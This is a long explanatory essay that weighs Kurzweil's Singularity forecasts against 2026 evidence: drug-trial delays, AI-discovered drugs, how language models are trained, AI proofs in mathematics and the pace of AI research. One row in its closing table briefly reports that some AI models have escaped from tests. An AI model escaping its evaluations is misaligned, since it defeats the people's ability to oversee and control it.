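Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to exponential growth and the rest to slow progress. Suppose also that exponential growth would make a poor first decade 90 percent likely, and slow progress would make it 98 percent likely. These figures are invented, but they have to be close together, because trials take years on either view. After the poor decade,

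new odds = 1/4 × 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.23

That is a probability of about 19 percent. The lack of cures that Horgan pointed to should have changed this person's estimate by one percentage point, so Saenz was almost right about it. But the calculation doesn't support believers either.

### Signs that should appear before the cures

Some measurements should distinguish the two views well before national death rates can. If biologists were learning to control disease at an exponential rate, they should get better at choosing which drugs to test. A larger share of the drugs that enter human trials should then win approval, and the cost of each approved drug should fall.

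Neither has clearly happened. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report from October 2026, says that around 12 percent of drug candidates win approval, a share that has changed little in decades. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites an estimate that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. The long decline in new drugs per dollar stopped around 2010, but that is not exponential improvement.

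Suppose exponential growth had a 60 percent chance of clearly raising the approval rate by now, and slow progress only a 10 percent chance. An unchanged rate would then multiply the odds of exponential growth over slow progress by 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. Someone who started out 20 percent confident in exponential growth would end up 10 percent confident, a much bigger change than the lack of cures in 2010 justified.

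Even these measures have faults. Companies may use better tools to attempt harder diseases, which would hold down the approval rate while knowledge improved. The rate is also years out of date, since a drug approved in 2026 probably entered human trials before 2020. Stricter regulation, one suggested cause of Eroom's law, can raise the cost of each drug.

### Long delays and near dates

Kurzweil predicts longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s, which the table treats as 2032, and the Singularity in 2045. Subtracting the delay between research and use from each date gives the latest year in which the necessary work could begin. The delay in the table's top row comes from *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, which traced 22 new cancer treatments in German medical guidelines and found an average of about nine years between the first human trial and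 a recommendation.

| Delay | Work that must have begun | For use by 2032 | For use by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | First human trial | 2023 | 2036 |
| 17 years | Original research | 2015 | 2028 |
| 23 years | Original research | 2009 | 2022 |

If findings take 17 years to reach wide use, treatments in wide use by 2045 must rest on findings made by 2028. Treatments in wide use by 2032 must rest on findings from 2015 or earlier, and their first human trials should already have taken place.

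A few drugs will reach patients faster than average, as crizotinib did. But longevity escape velocity would require a steady supply of treatments for the most common causes of death, so the typical delay matters more than the shortest one.

A believer who blames the record of 2010 on long delays between research and use must therefore allow for similar delays when setting dates for the 2030s, unless he has a reason to expect them to shrink.

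The delay between research and use can be shortened. In the study of 101 promising discoveries, those with an author from industry moved into human testing about eight times as fast as the others (plausible range three to nineteen). Companies may have picked the most practical ideas, but money and experience probably helped too. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) examines how that process could take 17 months instead of 17 years, and the vaccine makers took even less time. Their example is less encouraging than it looks, because scientists had been injecting messenger RNA into mice since 1990, and the virus was so common that a trial could show protection within months. Researchers testing a drug against ageing can't expect results that quickly.

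### Amodei's compressed century

Believers mostly expect AI to shorten the delay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the most careful case for this in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He is not a typical believer, and he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

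He uses "powerful AI" to mean something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". This AI would do biologists' whole job, not just analyse their data. It would also invent methods and direct experiments, through laboratory robots or by instructing people.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more clever researchers, because the same few people often make several of them and some could have been made much sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them at the same time.

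He then has to deal with clinical trials. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. A standard rule of thumb supports him. To have a good chance of detecting an effect, a trial needs roughly

patients in each group = 16/d²

where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group. A drug four times as effective needs 25. Amodei expects that with much better drugs, and the kind of speed regulators showed during the pandemic, the whole process could take about a year per drug.

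The rule doesn't account for time, though. Researchers who want to know whether a drug still works after five years have to wait five years, however clever its designer was. Testing for safety also takes many people, and a stronger drug doesn't reduce the number needed. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

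Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that experiments have an irreducible delay, that studies of long-term outcomes can take decades, and that drugs against ageing will need to be tested in a faster way. He hopes that AI will build models of cells and animals, or even simulations, that predict what will happen in people. If it can't, his timetable fails for ageing, the part that matters most to Kurzweil's forecast.

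Many more discoveries would also be expensive to test. Companies spend about $140 billion a year on human trials, according to KSL. If AI produced ten times as many drug candidates, and they cost as much to test and failed as often as today's, testing them all would cost $1.4 trillion a year. So besides speeding up discovery, AI has to make candidates better or trials cheaper.

### Where AI has saved time so far

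The clearest gains have come before human trials begin. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a drug for a lung-scarring disease, later named rentosertib, for which AI chose both the target protein and the molecule to act on it. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, went from choosing the protein to having a candidate drug in 18 months, a stage that Singh says usually takes three to four years. Saving about two years is impressive, but the whole process can last 15, and about eleven of those years would remain even if AI cut this stage to nothing.

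Success in trials would matter more. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the US regulator's rough figures for each stage. About 70 percent of drugs pass Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 33 percent of those pass Phase 2, which looks for signs of a benefit, and 25 to 30 percent of those pass the large Phase 3 trials. Together, these rates mean that 6 or 7 percent of drugs pass all three phases. Other estimates put the total at 12 percent, but the differences between phases matter more here. If AI raised the Phase 1 rate to 90 percent and changed nothing else, the total would rise only to about 8 percent, whereas doubling the Phase 2 rate would double the total.

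So far AI has helped at the early, less important stage of drug trials. Bilodeau reports that drugs developed with AI tend to do better than others in Phase 1 but may not keep that advantage later. Verge Genomics used AI to develop a drug for motor neurone disease, but it did not get past an early trial. Drug companies seem cautious. Singh notes that in several partnerships announced in 2025 at more than $5 billion each, they paid only 2 percent upfront, with the rest due only if the drugs succeed.

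Some companies are trying to predict trial results. In July 2026 BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, sent Reuters its forecasts for several large trials before the results were known. By October it had been right about five of six, including its prediction that a Novartis drug for a muscle-wasting disease would disappoint. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine, so six forecasts are too few to establish much. Biogen's Diana Gallagher objects that software trained on past trials may lean toward predicting failure, which is often the right prediction in drug development. If such forecasts prove reliable, they could save companies from running many trials that would fail, but promising drugs would still have to be tested in trials.

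### The AI drugs in late trials

AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, last checked on 18 November 2026, lists no approved drug that AI discovered. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda, which is developing it, expects the US regulator's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Zasocitinib's status as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and Nimbus's head of research has declined to call zasocitinib the first AI drug.

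Zasocitinib is a useful test of Amodei's argument because it works so well. In the two main trials, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. A trial with roughly a dozen patients per group would usually detect a difference that large. But Takeda's results come from nearly 3,000 patients, because the company also had to compare the pill with an existing treatment, follow patients for a year and look for side effects. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so a decision in early 2027 would come after about seven years. That is less than the 11.5 years in the earlier table, but much more than one year.

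Rentosertib is further behind. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres among those on the highest dose and fell by 20 among those on placebo. A Phase 3 trial began in China in September 2026 and will treat about 320 patients for a year. Its main results are due in October 2029.

Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve an antibody for severe asthma, which is also in Phase 3. The company gave the first patient a dose in January 2026 but does not expect to finish enrolling all 1,572 people until the first half of 2028. Results should follow about a year later. If both drugs succeed, they will probably reach patients around 2030, only a year or two before Kurzweil expects medicine to start extending lives faster than people age.

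## Did machine intelligence turn out to need an understanding of the brain?

Horgan and Kurzweil disagreed about much else, but both linked machine intelligence to understanding the brain. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's principles, and Horgan thought neuroscientists were too far from understanding them. Neuroscientists still can't explain how a human brain works. But in November 2026 an AI system helped to prove the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, so its builders must have managed without that understanding.

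### Three routes to the software

Allen and Greaves considered other routes in 2011. In the outline of their argument by AI Impacts, the software for human-level AI could come from any of three sources:

- a detailed scientific understanding of the brain
- a way of duplicating brains
- something equivalent to a brain, built from scratch

They thought all three routes unlikely to succeed by 2045. Understanding the brain in time would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience. Duplicating it would take more than a good scan. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy alone, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. For building intelligence from scratch, they saw no sign that AI research was speeding up, and they expected their complexity brake to slow it too.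 In a passage collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they say even this route depends on a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

This kind of argument is fragile because it fails if even one route succeeds. Suppose each of the three routes had a 10 percent chance of success by 2045. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. Allen and Greaves could answer that the routes weren't independent, since the same brake acted on all of them.

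Early critics defended different routes, and Cannon (2011) chose duplication in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He argued that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it, and that brain scanners were improving exponentially. He saw no reason why scanners couldn't capture a brain's activity as well as its structure. But functional magnetic resonance imaging, which he mentioned, tracks blood flow, and each point in a typical scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Nobody has convincingly emulated even a worm's brain, so Allen and Greaves have been right about duplication so far.

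A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. Allen and Greaves had complained that AI was brittle, and that a medical program full of facts about the body couldn't infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. The commenter guessed that once a machine could make that inference, human-level AI would probably be close. Chatbots have been able to answer such questions for several years.

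### How a language model learns

The machines that answer them came from the third route. Engineers build a language model roughly as follows:

1. They collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens.
2. They set up a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, which start out random.
3. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next.
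4. A program compares these probabilities with the token that really does come next, and calculates an error.
5. The program works out whether raising each adjustable number slightly would make the error larger or smaller, and nudges the number in the better direction.
6. The computers repeat steps 3 to 5 over trillions of tokens.

The usual measure of error, called the loss, is

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the correct token)

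If the network gave the correct token a 10 percent chance, the loss is about 2.3. At 50 percent it is about 0.7, and at 100 percent it is zero. Engineers average the loss over a large sample of text.

Step 5 would be far too slow if the program had to test billions of numbers one at a time. A method called backpropagation finds the right direction for all of them at once by working backward through the network from the error.

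All this is known as pretraining, and it produces a system that continues text. Predicting text takes skill. For example, a network that can do sums will predict the next line of a worked sum better than one that can't. Engineers then train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem many times and training makes the choices behind the successful attempts more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. None of these steps requires anyone to supply a fact about the brain.

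### What the builders borrowed from brain science

The design of the network itself came partly from biology. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a drastically simplified nerve cell. Today's version multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The weights are loosely like the strengths of synapses, and they make up most of what training adjusts.

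Psychologists and cognitive scientists did much of the later work. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jay McClelland* introduces one of them, a Stanford cognitive scientist who wrote an influential book on neural networks with David Rumelhart. Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton were co-authors of the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular.

Reinforcement learning grew partly out of research on how animals tend to repeat actions that bring rewards. Neuroscience has also borrowed from reinforcement learning. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like the error signal in a reinforcement-learning program. Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and co-founded DeepMind, said in an interview that CodeProject reposted that interesting AI algorithms should suggest what to look for in the brain.

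Machine intelligence did borrow these ideas from the study of the brain, but most of the borrowing happened long ago. An artificial neuron leaves out nearly everything that makes real neurons difficult to study, including the timing of their signals and the chemicals that act beyond synapses. Nobody has clear evidence that brains use backpropagation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from research on machine translation in 2017. For each token, it computes a weighted average of information from every earlier token, an operation that suits graphics chips. Its inventors called this "attention", a word from psychology. At the time, nobody had a wiring map of the nervous system of any adult animal more complex than a worm, or an agreed theory of how people understand a sentence.

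Allen and Greaves assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could write it into software. But with enough text and computing power, training produced workable settings that nobody could have written. Their own bird example also counts against that assumption, since engineers learned to build aircraft without simulating a bird. Those engineers did come to understand lift, though, while the people who train language models still can't explain most of what happens inside them. Cannon was therefore right that a machine could think usefully before anybody understood how, although he expected that machine to be a scanned brain.

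The shortcut uses data inefficiently. Crossley and Kaplan, in *Will there ever be a supercomputer that can think like HAL?*, point out that image-recognition networks may need millions of labelled pictures, while people learn to sort objects from relatively few examples and with little explicit correction. Some researchers conclude that the brain will still matter. Fast Company Middle East's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles* predicts that systems modelled on how brains learn by sensing and moving will replace today's methods.

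The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher makes a gentler version of this criticism. In Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, she compares the brain to a Swiss Army knife and language models to just a "really great corkscrew", with no capacity for perception, memory or navigation. That description is out of date, because current models take in pictures, keep notes and operate computers for hours, though they are much less useful for physical work such as cooking or construction.

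So the slow progress of neuroscience, which Horgan cited against the whole forecast, is very weak evidence about when machines will match people. It would become somewhat stronger evidence if language models stopped improving, for example at learning from experience, and researchers had to go back to the brain for ideas.

Software that many people call intelligent arrived by the mid-2020s, about when Kurzweil expected it, but the brain models he expected it to come from did not, which also weakens his reasoning.

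### What AI could do by late 2026

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, that a certain function equals zero only on one particular line, apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understood. It matters because the zeros on that line control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model.

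According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. Alpöge chose directions to explore, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces an announcement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the next day. It said that they had confirmed the code proved the correct statement, and that several independent checking programs had accepted it.

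Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". But people may have been able to solve the problem unaided. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

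Few people expected this three months earlier. In August an unreleased version of Claude had improved a bound in a closely related problem from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic saying it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis itself "no closer to being solved" than a week before. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested in October that people and AI together might solve it by 2050.

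Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that people had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, most recently with this proof. Some of the work needed almost no human help. In August, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic says people contributed no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem.

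Mathematicians had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but the result OpenAI released on 26 October overturned a different assumption, about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for *n* variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis it must always grow in proportion to *n*. OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's refutation with no human input.

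With a slower-growing exponent such as √n, a method would take 2^√n steps, which for 100 variables is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The real algorithm is much more complicated than this example, and a slower-growing exponent doesn't guarantee a fast program in practice. But many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis, and they have now lost that support, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Whether P equals NP, the most famous question in the field, is still open.

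Outside mathematics, the results are more mixed. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large rise in thirteen months, but the best agent still falls short on most of the projects.

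### How fast is it going?

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by the company's own models.

Even taken at face value, 26 percent is not an explosion. If Claude did its share instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, and it would grow quickly if Claude's share kept rising.

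Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a study of Anthropic by the evaluators at METR. The study found that progress had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, since METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's internal measure of ability.

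Another METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), uses figures that OpenAI published on 22 November for the loss of its successive base models on the company's own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further tenfold increase in training usually brings a smaller improvement than the last. This is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't establish that AI researchers caused the change. Nobody knows exactly how much a given fall in loss adds to a model's practical abilities.

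Noahpinion also summarises the case against an explosion. Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that returns were diminishing, and that progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's figures have since undermined the last point. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the one before.

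The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to superhuman within a few years. The comparison fits small programming problems with a clear score. It fits less well when researchers are choosing which expensive training run to try next, because a proof checker returns a result within hours or days, while a training run may take months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", now thinks AI is advancing faster than it had expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They now give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of beating top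 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so if that estimate is wrong, little else supports the forecast. Still, it makes Kurzweil's date of 2029, which seemed far too early to most people in 2005, look fairly cautious.

### "Now, like, in the singularity"

Some company heads think the singularity has already begun. Elon Musk declared that it had in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. In May, Hassabis said that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman went further on a podcast released on 25 July, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. Meanwhile, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave only an 11 percent chance that OpenAI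 would announce human-level AI by the end of the year.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained that none of these men had defined the term. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, therefore tried several definitions himself and rejected the claim under each:

- Technology is not beyond human control, because people could still switch it off.
- People have not merged with computers and become much cleverer.
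- The future has not become impossible to foresee.
- No machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual task, as Good required.

Marcus judged the last of these using ten tests from a bet about human-level AI, and counted at most two that existing systems could pass. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer description. He wrote in July, before the autumn's mathematical results, but those results would not change his answer on merging or on control. His point that companies were quietly rehiring staff is weaker. It shows that employers overestimated what AI could do for them that year, but they could have done so even if progress was very fast.

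Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed talk of the Singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Nick Bostrom gave a more careful answer, comparing the Singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which a person can cross without noticing anything unusual. He saw "first stirrings" of AI improving itself, but said that current systems can't keep learning as they work, like a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. If Bostrom's comparison to an event horizon is right, neither the fact that daily life seems normal nor Altman's feeling that the moment has come is evidence of whether it has.

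The Australian economist John Quiggin was more dismissive in October. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away, and reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. The review describes the paradox that people who work with computers feel that technology is racing ahead while much of the rest of life hardly changes. Quiggin could download shelves of text in minutes, but the printed book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time.

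His follow-up, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, came out nine days after the Riemann proof and is less certain. It turns the question into one about spending. When computation gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and the elasticity of demand, ε, measures how much more. If it stays constant,

spending on computation = constant × price^(1 − ε)

If the price falls to a hundredth of what it was, spending stays the same when ε is 1, rises tenfold when ε is 1.5, and falls to a tenth when ε is 0.5. Quiggin writes that for decades ε has been so close to 1 that information technology's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. Truly superintelligent agents would push ε well above 1, until AI took over the economy. Otherwise, AI will transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at present,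 but says nobody can tell.

### What would count as arrival?

These writers disagree less about AI than about the word "Singularity". Quiggin says the Singularity is postponed, but his second scenario is close to the view of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that it has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes Aaronson's explanation that he still has to unload the dishwasher but doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

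| The Singularity begins when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI helps to improve AI | Already happening, with people in charge |
| AI improves itself without people | Not yet |
| A machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity | Not yet; the best agent fails most freelance projects |
| Technology changes faster than unaided people can follow | True of some mathematics, but not of most of life |
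| People can no longer control the technology | Not yet, though some models have escaped from tests |
| People merge with machines | Not yet |

ABC News interpreted Altman's claim to mean that AI can now improve itself, which is close to the top row. The word "singularity" can therefore be accurate in a podcast and still badly mislead a listener who has read Good or Kurzweil. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil calls the term a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence. Nothing that happened in 2026 would meet that description.

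"Human-level" also has more than one meaning. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* argues that AI became general several years ago, as soon as people began using pretrained language models interactively, because such a model can attempt any task a person can describe. Marcus's standard is that a machine must do those tasks as well as the best people, which no AI can do yet.

Aaronson proposes a good check on critics who keep raising their demands. He asks whether, if someone had sent the news of September 2026 back twenty years, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI Singularity, and he answers "yes, absolutely". But a reader in 2006 would probably have assumed that a machine able to solve such problems could also do nearly everything else, and that assumption was wrong. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics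 and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky takes the opposite view of the Riemann proof. He called it the result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Naming a test in advance is sound practice, but people chose this one because they believed only a very general intelligence could pass it. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index, where people don't know beforehand which kind of ability a project will require, will make it clearer whether that belief was correct.

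### Which of the forecasts does this support?

Progress in AI strongly supports the forecast that machines will equal and then surpass people at intellectual work. They have already done so in parts of mathematics, and Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI is now well within the range of informed opinion. METR's figures give some support to Good's predicted intelligence explosion, though a year of faster progress can't show how long the faster pace will last.

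Progress in AI gives much less support to the forecast that people will merge with machines. A program running on a server doesn't connect anyone's brain to a computer, and people who work with Claude do so by typing.

Uploading requires duplicating the brain, which AI developers didn't need to do. Language models make Kurzweil's modest "You 2" look quite achievable, but they don't provide the missing brain measurements that an emulation would need.

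Ageing raises a different problem. Quiggin noticed in 2005 that Kurzweil's medical forecasts assumed AI would "smooth out any rough spots" in biology. AI has advanced fastest in fields where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. For example, the Lean community confirmed the Riemann proof in about a day. Researchers have no such checker for a drug against ageing, and AI has so far done more to speed up the search for candidate drugs than to shorten the trials.

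The history of medicine also gives little reason to expect lifespans to follow computing power. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, answers a writer who had cited 3D images of her unborn children as evidence that the Singularity was here. In 1900, about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. By 1970 the figure was about 20, and it is now a little under 6. Most of the improvement came from things like sanitation and antibiotics, before ordinary people had computers. Infant deaths can't fall much further, so the recent slowdown doesn't prove that medicine has stalled. Deaths in old age leave far more room for improvement, but AI hasn't yet produced a comparable fall in them.
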